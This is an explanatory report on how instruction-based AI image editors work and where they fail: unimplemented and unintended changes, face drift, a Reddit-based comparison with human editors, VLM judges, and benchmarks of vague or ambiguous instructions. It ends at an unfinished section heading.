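# When an AI image editor does not do what you asked: misread instructions, unrequested changes and loss of control

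## How an AI image editor turns a sentence into a changed picture

An instruction-based image editor is an AI model that takes a picture and a sentence and returns a changed picture. The user supplies a photograph, called the source image, and types the change they want, such as a darker sky or a street without the parked van. The user does not have to select, paint or retouch anything. Such editors have spread since 2025, many of them inside chat assistants. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week from the company's tools alone, but does not separate edits from pictures made from scratch.

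The edited picture is often not quite what the user meant. For example, a user might submit a photograph of a brick wall with a metal sign on it and a passer-by below, and ask the editor to "remove the sign from the wall". In a correct result, the sign and its shadow are gone, plausible brickwork fills the gap, and the rest of the wall and the passer-by look as they did before. If all or part of the sign is still there, the result has an unimplemented change, meaning that something the user asked for is missing or incomplete. If the sign is gone but its shadow remains, the editor has followed the words but missed what the user evidently meant. This is a literal reading, though it could also be called an incomplete edit, depending on how much one takes the request to cover. If the sign and shadow are both gone but the bricks run in a different pattern and the passer-by's face is slightly different,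 the result has unintended changes, or side effects.

The scope of an instruction is everything it permits to change, including necessary consequences such as the disappearance of a removed object's shadow. An unintended change is a visible alteration outside that scope. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method around unimplemented and unintended changes, and does not count anything the request directly implies as unintended. *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines scope by area of the image. Under its definition, a request to replace a lamp authorises changes to the lamp and, within bounds, to its shadow or reflection, but not to a face, a caption or a distant object.

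It is not always easy to tell an unwanted change from a necessary one. Chen and colleagues list as a typical side effect an editor that removes a sign and also shifts the lighting of the entire scene. That is plainly a fault if the sign is metal and the scene is in daylight, but removing a neon sign at night should darken the pavement it was lighting. The source image also doesn't show the bricks behind the sign, so any editor has to make them up, and many different versions would be right.

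### Inside the editor

How an editor turns a sentence into a picture is public for open models, whose makers publish the trained network. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor of the same name from Black Forest Labs, and several later editors have a similar design.

The central network works on a compact numerical code, called a latent, instead of pixels. An autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress pictures and rebuild them, converts the source image into this code. The latent is laid out as a grid in which each cell, or token, represents a small patch of the picture. The program also converts the sentence into a row of tokens. It then fills a second grid, for the output, with random numbers, called noise, which will become the new picture.

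A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes the text, the source grid and the output grid together. A mechanism called attention lets every token use information from every other, so a patch of the future picture can draw on the word "sign", on its own neighbours, and on the patch in the same place in the source. Each image token carries its height and width in the frame, plus an index that separates source from output, so the network can match the same place in the two pictures. At each step the network computes a direction in which to shift the numbers in the output grid, and the program moves them a little that way. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text and the source stay fixed as conditions throughout, while the output tokens change at every step. Once the noise has turned into the code of a picture, the decoding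 half of the autoencoder generates the whole frame from it.

The training explains what the network is computing. Black Forest Labs collected millions of examples, each with a source image *y*, an instruction *c* and a finished picture *x*. Training blends the code of the finished picture with noise *ε*,

z_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε,

where *t* runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). The network has to predict ε − x, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. In use, the program starts at pure noise and follows the predicted directions backwards. What the network approximates is p(x | y, c), the distribution of pictures that could follow from this source and this sentence. Nothing in that expression marks any part of the frame as off limits.

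So the editor generates the passer-by's face and every brick again, even though the request concerned only the sign. After this full-frame regeneration, the face looks the same only if the model reproduced it well. He et al. count the lack of any explicit limit on where the edit happens as a main cause of excessive change, though there are other possible causes.

The result depends partly on chance because the editor starts from random noise. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) gave *InstructPix2Pix*, an early editor that works on a similar principle, the same picture and instruction with different starting noise and obtained many different edits. A user who runs the same request again gets different bricks, and possibly a different face. The model also had two adjustable weights, s_I for the source image and s_T for the sentence. At each step, the network made three estimates: one with neither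 source nor sentence, one with the source only, and one with both. The program multiplied the difference made by the source by s_I and the further difference made by the sentence by s_T, then added both results to the first estimate. A higher s_T gave a stronger edit, and a higher s_I kept more of the original layout. Brooks and colleagues found that s_T between 5 and 10 and s_I between 1 and 1.5 usually worked best, but they still adjusted the weights for each picture.

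Even an editor with nothing to change would return a slightly different picture, because the compression loses detail. Batifol and colleagues passed 4,096 photographs through their autoencoder and back without editing them, and measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 31.1 decibels. A higher PSNR means a closer match, and 31.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 3% of the full brightness range. The autoencoder of the older Stable Diffusion image generator scored 25.0 decibels, an error of nearly 6%. If the user edits the output again, these losses can accumulate along with other unintended changes, which is known as drift.

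A real edit alters areas that should stay the same far more than the compression does. Jiang and colleagues ran Qwen-Image-Edit, an open editor from Alibaba, on 1,053 requests for which people had outlined the area to change, and compared everything outside that area with the source. At 512 by 512 pixels, the score was 12.1 decibels, an error of about a quarter of the brightness range. On a subset of 160 requests at 1024 by 1024, the size that suits the model, it was 22.3 decibels, an error of roughly 8%. These figures may overstate the visible change, because a slight zoom or shift of the whole frame can sharply worsen a pixel-by-pixel score even though a viewer might hardly notice it.

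### Brushes, sliders and masks

Conventional editing software is much more predictable. The user explicitly controls each edit, either changing pixel values directly or applying a geometric or photometric rule. A brush alters the pixels it passes over. A brightness slider alters every pixel, but by a fixed rule, so the same setting gives the same result each time. To remove the sign, the user would have to copy bricks from elsewhere on the wall and blend the edges by hand, which is slow but leaves the passer-by's face unchanged.

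Inpainting lies between the two. The user, or another program, marks a region of the picture within which changes are allowed, the mask, and the model generates new content there. The software can then guarantee the rest by copying it from the source. In the version that Jiang and colleagues use, each pixel of the result is

W × (edited pixel) + (1 − W) × (previous pixel),

where W is 0 outside the mask, up to 1 inside it, and somewhere in between along a softened edge. Every pixel outside stays identical to the original, bit for bit. The difficulty moves to the drawing of the mask. One that hugs the sign leaves the shadow behind, and one that takes in the passer-by's head puts the face at risk again. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a bounded margin, a "halo", for shadows, reflections and local light. FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit work without a mask, which is a large part of their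 convenience.

Chat assistants add a step between the user and the picture. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, a language model handles the conversation and calls a separate image model as a tool. By default, the language model also determines whether the tool edits the picture already in the conversation or generates a new one, though a developer can force either. Someone who types "now without the sign" may therefore get a new picture with a different wall. For GPT-Image-1.5, a model from December 2025, developers can also set "input fidelity" to high or low. OpenAI describes this as how much effort goes into matching the input's style and features, especially facial features. The default is low.

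Companies keep most details of how their commercial editors work secret. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reports that OpenAI declined to say whether its Images 2.0 uses diffusion (gradually removing noise), autoregression (producing a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces words) or a mixture. The account of latents and noise above is reliable for open editors but may fit closed ones only loosely.

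### From InstructPix2Pix to the chat assistant

Earlier editing models mostly did a single job, such as imitating a painter's style, and the text-driven ones needed a description of the finished picture or a hand-drawn mask. InstructPix2Pix, released in November 2022, took commands instead, and the survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) lists it as the first study to learn editing from human instructions. No large set of before-and-after pictures with matching instructions existed, so Brooks and colleagues made one. They wrote 700 edits by hand and used them to tune the language model GPT-3, which then generated 454,445 examples of instructions with captions for the picture before and after. Stable Diffusion drew the pairs of pictures from the captions. The failures they published already included "undesired excessive changes" and edits that spread beyond the object named in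 the request. Other groups later built better datasets, including MagicBrush, which was annotated by people. In 2025 editing moved into general-purpose assistants, and new models came out faster. Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* dates OpenAI's GPT Image 1 to April of that year, FLUX.1 Kontext to May, and both Google's Nano Banana and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit to August.

Those models are already old. Arena (2026), a website where visitors vote on the output of competing models, ranked 64 editors on 16 November 2026 from about 32 million votes. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led, ahead of its faster variant, Flare, and the newer GPT-Image-2.6. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7, Grok Imagine Image 2.0, Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and Krea 3 Ultra were also near the top. The best open model was Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1. *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*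 (Martindale, 2026) reports that it has only 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) and runs on a home graphics card. The three versions of FLUX.1 Kontext ranked 55th, 57th and 58th. On Artificial Analysis' separate list, the version with public weights trails the leader by 325 points. Under the usual Elo formula, voters would prefer the leader's picture about 87% of the time. Chen and colleagues still worked on FLUX.1 Kontext in 2026, so a fault they find there may be rarer in the leading products.

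OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a model that is "better at editing only what you've asked for". Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found in early testing that it was much better than its predecessor at keeping people and pets looking like themselves. Both claims compare the model with an earlier version, and OpenAI's announcement gives no failure rate.

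### What different kinds of evidence can show

Collections of real requests show what people want from an AI image editor and how they word it, but a request alone does not show which results the person would have accepted.

Researchers can compare editors fairly by running them all on a benchmark, a fixed set of pictures and instructions, but the comparison covers only the cases in that set. KontextBench, which Batifol and colleagues drew from crowd-sourced real uses, has 1,026 picture-instruction pairs built on only 108 pictures.

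An editor's score also depends on who or what does the marking. Many researchers use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes pictures and text and answers in text. It can mark thousands of edits cheaply, but Chen and colleagues consider its single-number ratings noisy, with thresholds that shift from one image to the next. Scores for similarity to a reference picture are more repeatable, but they can be high even when the editor has changed nothing. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the untouched source image scored 0.868 for similarity to the correct result, while the direct output of Qwen-Image-Edit scored 0.666. Leaderboard votes record which of two results people like better, so a more attractive picture may well win even if the edit is wrong.

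Researchers can establish a cause by changing one part of an editor or its training and holding the rest fixed. These experiments usually need an open model, so researchers can only guess whether the same cause operates in a closed product.

Complaints and press tests come from tools in use and reveal failures that benchmark makers did not anticipate. They cannot show how often failures occur, because satisfied users have little reason to write in.

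Interviews, usually with few participants, can show what it is like to lose control of a picture and how people work around it. Controlled experiments can show that users feel more in control with one interface than with another, but people can feel in control of an edit that has changed a face without their noticing.

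## What people ask for and how often AI editors satisfy them

The fullest evidence on how AI editors handle real requests comes from r/PhotoshopRequest, a Reddit forum where people post a picture and ask strangers to change it, sometimes offering a few dollars. For *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks* (2025), Taesiri, Bolton and colleagues collected 83,000 requests from 2013 to early 2025 and 305,000 edits that forum members made in reply. They then ran AI editors on a sample of the requests and asked people to compare the results with the human edits. The paper was presented in 2026 at WACV, a computer vision conference, and Adobe, which makes Photoshop, lists it among its research publications.

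### What the requests contain

GPT-4o-mini, a small vision-language model from OpenAI, labelled each request by subject, action and how much freedom it left the editor. Taesiri and colleagues checked 100 of these labels by hand and found mistakes in about 5%. Just over half of the requests (53.5%) concerned people, their bodies or their clothes. Of the 15 actions, "delete" was the most common, at 32.9% of all actions, ahead of "adjust" (16.9%), which covers things like brightness and contrast, and "add" (12.3%). Because one request can involve several actions, a larger share of requests, roughly 44%, included a deletion. People typically wanted to remove photobombers, poles, bags, signs and acne.

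The study's creativity label describes how much freedom a request gives the editor, based on how widely the acceptable results could differ. Removing red-eye is low in creativity because any two competent editors would return nearly the same picture. Adding "a dramatic sky" is medium, and moving a landscape into a fantasy setting is high. Of the requests, 56% were low, 28% medium and 16% high, so more than half of the people posting had a fairly definite result in mind.

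Even a definite request usually leaves the editor to decide details, such as how warm to make a picture when someone asks for a warmer one. For *GoldiBench*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 960 posts from four editing communities, including r/PhotoshopRequest, and used two language models to check whether each request named a tool and a setting. In the two communities where people ask others to do the editing, 99% and 100% of requests named no tool.

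*REALEDIT* (Sushko, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mix of requests. Its 57,000 examples were posted between 2012 and 2021 on r/PhotoshopRequest and r/estoration, a forum for repairing old photographs. In the test portion, 31.9% of requests were to remove something, 14.5% to enhance the picture and 12.5% to add something. Some agreement with the larger study is to be expected, since both draw heavily on the same forum. A more informative comparison is with MagicBrush, an artificial dataset whose instructions came from paid annotators, where almost half of the requests are to add something. Sushko and colleagues suggest that real users ask for additions less often because people who take a photograph usually have what they wanted in the frame already. An editor can therefore do well on invented requests and still be bad at the edits people most often want.

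To test whether realistic examples help, researchers trained InstructPix2Pix further on about 39,000 of their own. Crowd workers compared its edits with those of six older open models on 200 test pictures. The retrained model scored 165 Elo points above the next best, which means voters would prefer its picture to that model's about 72% of the time. On removals, an automatic score out of 10 rose from 1.06 for the original InstructPix2Pix to 4.35, a large gain but still a poor score. The training set left out humorous and highly ambiguous requests, so the experiment has little bearing on those.

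Researchers who use real requests often tidy them up first, which can change their meaning. Sushko and colleagues had GPT-4o cut each post down to a short command. In their example, someone with a photograph from a grandmother's wake complains that the person who took it "put filters all over it" and asks for a more natural look. The shortened version is "Restore image damage and enhance clarity". It doesn't mention the filters, so an editor could follow it perfectly without addressing the complaint.

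### Human editors against AI editors

For the comparison, Taesiri and colleagues picked 328 requests, split almost evenly between low, medium and high creativity. Each had about five human edits. They ran three general-purpose editors, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ByteDance's SeedEdit, on every request where access and safety filters allowed it. Each editor received the request once in the poster's own words and once in a simplified version. The researchers also made three more edits per request with models from a pool of 46 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The pool included InstructPix2Pix and single-purpose tools such as object erasers, for which they drew masks by hand where necessary.

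The raters were 122 people in North America, a third of them professional image editors. They saw the source image, the request, one human edit and one AI edit, without knowing which edit was which. They then chose the edit that better satisfied the request or called it a tie. They cast 4,359 votes.

| Creativity of the request | Human edit preferred | AI edit preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70.1% | 21.1% | 8.8% |
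| Medium | 67.6% | 25.3% | 7.1% |
| High | 60.9% | 30.7% | 8.4% |
| All | 66.0% | 25.8% | 8.2% |

The AI editors did worst on precise requests, which make up most of the requests on the forum. Taesiri and colleagues suspect that raters care more about originality than detail when a request is open-ended. The votes also fit another explanation, that an open-ended request has a wider scope, so fewer of the editor's changes count as unintended.

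SeedEdit won 37.8% of its comparisons and GPT-4o 32.8%, while InstructPix2Pix, by then more than two years old, won only 9.6%. Simplifying the instruction made little difference, so the rambling style of Reddit posts was evidently not the main obstacle. With simplified instructions, SeedEdit's share of wins rose from 36.2% to 39.5%, and GPT-4o's fell from 33.6% to 32.1%.

AI editors got some of their worst results on tasks that ordinary software does exactly. Raters preferred the human edit in 81.4% of votes on cropping and 85.3% of votes on zooming. GPT-4o lost 68.6% of its votes on deletions. An eraser from the company BRIA, which only removes objects, lost 43.1%. That figure comes from only 65 votes, on requests that the researchers had chosen as suitable for the tool. SeedEdit beat the human editors at applying filters, styles and effects (54.0% to 41.4% of votes) and on pictures of animals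 (49.1% to 41.2%).

### The estimate of one third

The study's best-known figure is that AI can handle about a third of everyday editing requests. Taesiri and colleagues calculated it as

share handled = Σ D_v × A_v,

where D_v is the share of action v among all requested actions, and A_v is the share of votes on that action in which the AI edit won or tied. Deletions, for example, are 32.9% of actions, and AI edits won or tied 34.9% of the votes on them, so they contribute 11.5 percentage points. Adjustments contribute another 5.5. All 15 actions together come to 33.35%.

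The weighting has almost no effect, since AI edits won or tied 34.0% of all votes without it. Weighting by creativity instead, to undo the even split in the sample, gives about 32%. The choice of tools matters much more. The abstract presents the figure as what "the best AI editors" can do, but the calculation pools the votes for every tool, including very weak ones. The same calculation gives about 45% for SeedEdit alone and about 38% for GPT-4o alone. Even in early 2025, a person with access to the best of these editors could have expected a success rate above one in three.

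Winning or tying a vote also may not be the right test of handling a request. An AI edit can lose to a skilled human's and still be good enough, especially if it is free and arrives in seconds, while a tie may be between two bad edits. The human side also had an advantage, because forum members choose which requests to answer, whereas the researchers tried to run the general-purpose editors on all of them. But each AI edit faced a human edit picked at random, and a poster with five to choose from would take the best. The share of posters who would have been satisfied could therefore be higher or lower than the 33% from these votes.

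The people who posted the requests did not vote. Sushko and colleagues got feedback from some requesters by posting their own model's edits in reply to new requests on Reddit. One person thanked them for removing red-eye and marked the request as solved, and another liked how the model had smoothed the lighting after removing someone from the background. These are individual replies, so they don't show how often the edits succeeded.

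### Why AI edits won and lost

Taesiri and colleagues examined 206 of the top-rated AI edits that had won and a sample of 400 that had lost. The edit followed the request closely in 72% of the wins, while the AI editor had misunderstood the request in 43% of the losses.

The second figure is an average over tools that failed in different ways. Misunderstood requests accounted for 58% of Gemini's losses and 46% of SeedEdit's, but only 16% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o distorted facial identity in 78% of its losses, compared with 23% for SeedEdit and 14% for Gemini. It usually made the change the poster wanted, but it also made the person look like someone slightly different. This is a serious fault on a forum where over half of the requests concern people. Other unrequested changes appeared in 14% to 23% of the edits, depending on the model.

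Even among the 50 AI edits with the highest win rates, 22% contained changes unrelated to the request. When SeedEdit was asked to remove Aladdin, his monkey and a play button from a view of a city, it also added buildings. Raters may not notice such changes, or may not mind them in a stranger's picture, but the person who took the photograph might.

A separate test shows how changes to faces build up over repeated edits. The researchers generated portraits of people in white T-shirts and had GPT-4o and Gemini recolour the shirt eight times, feeding each output back in, before turning it white again. They measured how far each picture had moved from the original with DINOv2, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. For the five people they show, the average distance rose from 18 after one edit to 31 after nine with GPT-4o, and from 15 to 26 with Gemini.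 When they changed only the shirt with a conventional tool, the distance fell from 12 to 9. The shirt was white again by the ninth edit, so most of the remaining distance in the AI versions must come from changes to the rest of the picture.

Many of the unrequested changes made the picture prettier. The AI editors smoothed skin, improved the faces of pets and repaired damaged eyes when the request was only to remove something or cut out a background. To measure this, Taesiri and colleagues used the LAION aesthetic predictor, a program trained on human ratings to estimate how attractive a picture is. The images averaged 5.32 before editing, 5.56 after an AI edit and 5.18 after a human edit. The AI and human editors worked from the same requests, so the posters' wish for better-looking pictures cannot explain the gap.

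AI edits raised the score by a modest 0.24 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and about a third of them lowered it. The extra polish also did little to win votes. The score had gone up in 68.2% of the AI edits that beat a human edit and in 64.6% of those that lost. The study did not test why AI editors tend to raise the score.

### How well vision-language models agreed with people

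The researchers also gave the pairs of edits to three vision-language models, to find out whether a VLM judge could stand in for human raters. People strongly preferred the human edits, whereas the models split their choices about evenly between human and AI. Taesiri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often the judge and the person agreed and p_e is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 did best, with only 0.22. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored slightly lower. When the AI edit came from GPT-4o, o1 chose it 83.9% of the time, and its agreement with people fell to 0.05.

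The researchers examined 100 cases in which all three models disagreed with the human rater. In 18, the models missed a change in the identity of a person or animal, and in 15 they favoured an excessive edit, such as one with brighter colours or a new background. They hallucinated details in 9 cases and misread the request in 8. VLM judges therefore tended to overlook or reward the side effects that lost AI editors votes among people. However, 48 of the 100 cases involved other errors by the judges or real differences of taste, on which no judge could agree with everyone.

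These models are old, and newer ones do better under some conditions. Yang and colleagues tested judges on edits with a known correct strength. Without a picture of the correct result, judges built on five open models accepted 55% of edits at half the correct strength and 58% at triple strength, compared with 84% of correct edits. When shown the correct result, GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 judged 86% of 348 test pairs correctly, compared with 80% for people. Requests on Reddit, however, have no single correct result to show a judge.

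### Newer editors and other users

The editors in the Reddit comparison all date from early 2025 or before. Several generations of better models have followed, so the 33% figure and GPT-4o's record with faces don't describe the leading products of late 2026. The findings on what people ask for should stay accurate for longer, because deletion was the most common action throughout the twelve years of data.

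No later study seems to have repeated the comparison with human editors on newer models. In *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026), 30 volunteers judged edits made for RealEdit requests without knowing which model had made them, but they compared the models only with one another. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) drew its task types from more than 16,000 real requests and examples, and reported a score of 4.076 out of 5 for GPT-Image-2 on single-image edits. That score is not comparable with the Reddit votes, because a vision-language model assigned it and the instructions were synthetic, averaging 79 tokens.

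People who post on a forum for human help are also unusual. Some have no editing software, some want a careful job on a picture that matters to them, and some have presumably tried an AI editor already and disliked the result. Recent requests may therefore be harder than the ones people usually give to an AI editor, and if so, the study understates how often these tools succeed. About 60% of the posts that Taesiri and colleagues collected date from before December 2022, when hardly anyone had an instruction-based editor, so few of those posters could have been disappointed by one. Sushko and colleagues add that Reddit's users are predominantly Western, younger and male.

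*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, looks at more ordinary use. It covers 2.1 million conversations from the first quarter of 2026 in which people used the Nano Banana image models in Google's Gemini assistant. The researchers used software to group the conversations by topic and a language model to answer set questions about each one. To protect privacy, they saw only totals with some random noise added, not the prompts or pictures.

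The range of uses is much wider than on Reddit. People asked for product photographs on white backgrounds, clothes in other colours, logos, restaurant menus, floor plans, chemistry diagrams and new furniture in their rooms. They also turned themselves into oil paintings and made their friends bald. In the social and viral group, nearly 80% of conversations involved people, so keeping a face recognisable matters here as well. For a shop or an architect, an unrequested change could be more than an annoyance. A product photograph with the wrong buckle, for example, misdescribes the goods.

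The analysis does not show whether deletion is the most common request outside Reddit, because it mixes edits with images made from scratch. For leisure use, Tucker-Ray and colleagues also kept only the topics that matched known social media trends, so someone who removed a stranger from a holiday photo would probably not be counted. Nobody could check the language model's answers against the original conversations, and the researchers treat their figures as rough indications.

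The researchers also did not measure whether the pictures were any good, but they counted what people did next. In the social and viral group, people were about twice as likely to start again with the same or nearly the same prompt as to ask for a small change to the picture they had. Among countries with enough data, Cambodia had the highest share of conversations with such a restart, at 21.2%. Some people must have been unhappy with the result, but others may just have wanted a second version to choose from, and the prompts alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

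## Tests of vague, indirect and ambiguous instructions

In 43% of cases where an AI edit lost to a human edit on a Reddit request, the AI had misunderstood the request. These misunderstandings include several kinds of mistake, which need different remedies.

An editor may follow the words of a request without doing what the user meant. In *CLARA*, Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) gave image systems a photograph of a dirty desk and the instruction "clean it". They note that a system could respond to such requests by removing every object in the scene. That would clear the desk, but its owner presumably wanted to keep whatever wasn't rubbish.

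An editor may also do what the request says but miss something it implies. *Is This Edit Correct?* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "make it look like this man has finished shaving". The editor has to remove the foam and also the stubble, which the instruction doesn't mention.

Sometimes the editor changes the wrong object, or too many. *MIRAGE* (Liu and Alaniz, 2026) reports that FLUX.2, a newer open editor from Black Forest Labs, changed all three sculptures in a picture to marble when asked to change the leftmost one. That instruction made clear which sculpture to change, but some instructions are ambiguous. If the user writes "the cup" and the picture shows two, even a perfect editor can't be sure which one to change.

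Many results may satisfy an open-ended request, and the editor may produce one the user didn't have in mind. In *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing*, Mao, Cai and colleagues (2025) told their editor, VAREdit, to "make the sky louder", and it removed a cloud.

Although these mistakes can overlap, knowing more about the world would help an editor with the stubble but not with the two cups, because only the user can resolve that ambiguity.

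### Edits with an unstated consequence

Most research on indirect instructions uses requests that have one right answer, which the editor has to work out. *Envisioning Beyond the Pixels* (2025) introduced RISEBench, a set of 360 such cases. They cover time (how fruit looks after it rots), cause and effect (ice cream in the sun), space (the same object from another angle) and logic (the way through a maze). The best editor tested, GPT-4o's image generator, solved 28.9% of the cases.

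In *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) expanded the test to 1,000 cases and called it RISEBench++. They added counterfactual cases, such as a scene where a familiar law of physics no longer holds, and hybrid cases, which chain three to five edits. A VLM judge gives each result three scores from 1 to 5, for making the right change, preserving everything else and looking plausible. The editor solves a case only if it gets 5 on all three.

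The table gives the percentage of cases solved with English instructions. The last row shows an experiment in which a language model rewrote each instruction before the editor received it.

| Editor | All | Counterfactual | Causal | Temporal | Spatial | Hybrid | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 56.6 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 67.5 | 64.0 | 39.0 | 27.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 54.6 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 51.5 | 38.0 | 36.0 |
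| HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct (best open model) | 23.0 | 21.0 | 37.5 | 30.5 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 12.9 | 17.0 | 16.5 | 16.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B, rewritten instructions | 40.5 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

The best score has almost doubled since 2025, probably because editors have improved rather than because the questions have become easier. GPT-Image-1, OpenAI's model from April 2025, solved 31.8% of the new cases, close to the best score on the old ones. Logic remains the weakest area for the leading models, but people rarely ask a photo editor to solve logic puzzles such as sudoku. The causal and temporal cases are more relevant to ordinary requests, and the best editors still fail about three in ten of them.

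Some of those failures may be the judge's mistakes. Yang and colleagues had four people score 200 edits and compared their average scores with the judge's. The rank correlation was 0.84 for making the right change, 0.61 for preserving the rest and 0.41 for plausibility, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Because a case needs full marks on everything to count as solved, it can fail on plausibility alone, where the judge agreed least with people.

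Ding and colleagues got much lower scores with another 1,000 cases, called RE-Edit, which include the man who has finished shaving. GPT-5.1 drafted most of the requests, an image generator made the source images, and a VLM judge marked each edit as a pass or a fail. On the cause-and-effect cases, the best of 12 editors, Google's Nano Banana, passed 15.5%. It averaged 7.6 out of 10 for carrying out the explicit instruction, so it usually did much of what was explicitly asked but missed the implied effects.

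On RISEBench++, Nano Banana solved 52.5% of the causal cases. Both teams deliberately chose difficult cases, and they used different judges, so neither percentage measures how often an ordinary request will go wrong.

### Requests that could refer to several objects

Editors have trouble picking out one object among several even when the instruction identifies it. In RE-Edit, ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 had the best score for changing the right target, at 53.4%. *RefEdit* (2025) also tests this, with 200 images, half of which show several objects that are hard to tell apart. Liu and Alaniz's MIRA-Bench has 100 images, each with three to five similar objects, and the editor must make five separate changes from one prompt.

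The researchers made sure that all these instructions have a correct reading. Ding and colleagues excluded cases with an ambiguous target. For *WiseEdit* (2025), another benchmark, researchers had GPT-4 reword the instructions, partly to remove ambiguity. *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) explains that if a request is unclear, researchers can't easily agree on the correct result, which they need to compare editors fairly.

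This is sensible for a ranking, but it leaves out the case of the two cups. The scores measure how well an editor finds "the leftmost cup", but not whether it would respond to "the cup" by choosing one, changing both or asking. People do write this way. In *IRIS* (2026), a study of questions about pictures, ten people wrote their own questions about the same images, and at least two asked about a mug without saying which of the two mugs they meant. The study was designed to collect ambiguous questions, though, so it can't show how common they are in normal use.

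### Open-ended and creative requests

Ventura, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Editor's Choice*, took on requests with many acceptable results. Their definition rests on whether most people would pick out the same things to change, and whether they would expect the same change. If both hold, the request is either explicit, like "turn the toy green", or implicit, like "swap the sofa's color with the toy's color", where the editor first has to see what the colours are. If either fails, the request is abstract. They describe the freedom this leaves the editor as

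freedom ∝ |K(p | I)|,

where K is the set of visibly different edits that would satisfy the instruction *p* for the source image *I*, and the bars mean the size of that set. For the green toy it is about 1, ignoring small differences in shade. For "make the dog look like it just returned from a long rainy trip" it is large, because the editor could wet the fur, put the dog in a bathtub or add an umbrella.

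The test set has 470 abstract requests to edit 257 photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them in the voices of invented people, and the researchers checked each request. Every abstract request is paired with an explicit one that spells out one way of fulfilling it. For "The heating just broke", the explicit request is to add frost to the edges of the window and a wool blanket to the sofa.

To score an edit, a vision-language model lists the things in the original picture. Before it sees the edited image, it labels each one as something that should change, may change or should stay the same. It then compares the edit with these expectations and gives an overall score from 1 to 10. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash scored highest at 9.52, followed by GPT-Image-1.5 at 9.34. The best open model, Qwen-Image-Edit, scored 7.48, and FLUX.1 Kontext scored 5.10.

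These scores are much better than those on RISEBench++, partly because the judge only checks whether an editor's changes make sense for the request. It does not check whether a particular user would have wanted the dog in a bathtub. A 9.52 therefore shows that the editor can produce a sensible interpretation, which may not be the one a real user had in mind.

Human raters also saw a smaller gap between editors, giving FLUX.1 Kontext 7.69 and Gemini 3.1 Flash 9.66 on a sample of 60 requests. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the human scores, and the raters agreed only moderately with one another. Some of the researchers work at Google, which made the top-ranked model, but the human raters scored GPT-Image about the same, at 9.67.

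Ventura and colleagues found that open models tended to change too little when a request was abstract, while closed models were more likely to change too much and lose parts of the original scene. Closed models scored up to 9% higher on abstract requests than on the explicit versions. Open models generally needed the explicit versions, but long, detailed instructions often led them to change things they should have kept.

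A creative request can also be difficult because it asks for so much. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CREval*, had GPT-4o write 874 elaborate instructions, such as turning an animal into a mascot, a portrait into a stamp or an object into LEGO. These are closer to the viral uses of image editors than to the repairs people request on Reddit. For each one, vision-language models wrote at least 15 yes-or-no questions about the result, about 13,000 in all, and GPT-4o answered them. The final score is

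S = 0.4 × instruction following + 0.4 × visual consistency + 0.2 × visual quality.

Visual consistency means keeping what makes the subject recognisable, and its questions are weighted from 1 to 3. If the user wants the subject of *Girl with a Pearl Earring* as a keychain, the earring gets a 3, so an editor that leaves it out loses more points than one that omits a minor detail. Seedream 4.0 ranked first and Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 second, both ahead of GPT-Image-1. The editors were clearly weak at staying consistent with the source. All of these models date from 2025, so the ranking is out of date. The test measures how editors handle long instructions more than vague ones, because each instruction describes the wanted result in detail.

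Mao and colleagues tested VAREdit with vague wording, though only on a few pictures. "Look better" and "add some style" produced no edit, and "make the sky louder" removed the cloud from the picture. When they gave it contradictory instructions, it produced a compromise for "happy-and-sad", but it tended to ignore the blue when an instruction named both red and blue.

They conclude from a handful of examples that VAREdit is fairly robust and behaves predictably, which is a strong claim for so little evidence. Returning the picture unchanged does no damage, but the person who typed "look better" wanted something done, and can't tell from the result whether the editor misunderstood the request or understood it and didn't act on it.

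### What an editor should do with an open request

Researchers disagree about whether an editor should take a vague, indirect or ambiguous instruction literally, infer the user's intent, ask the user what they meant, or offer several versions.

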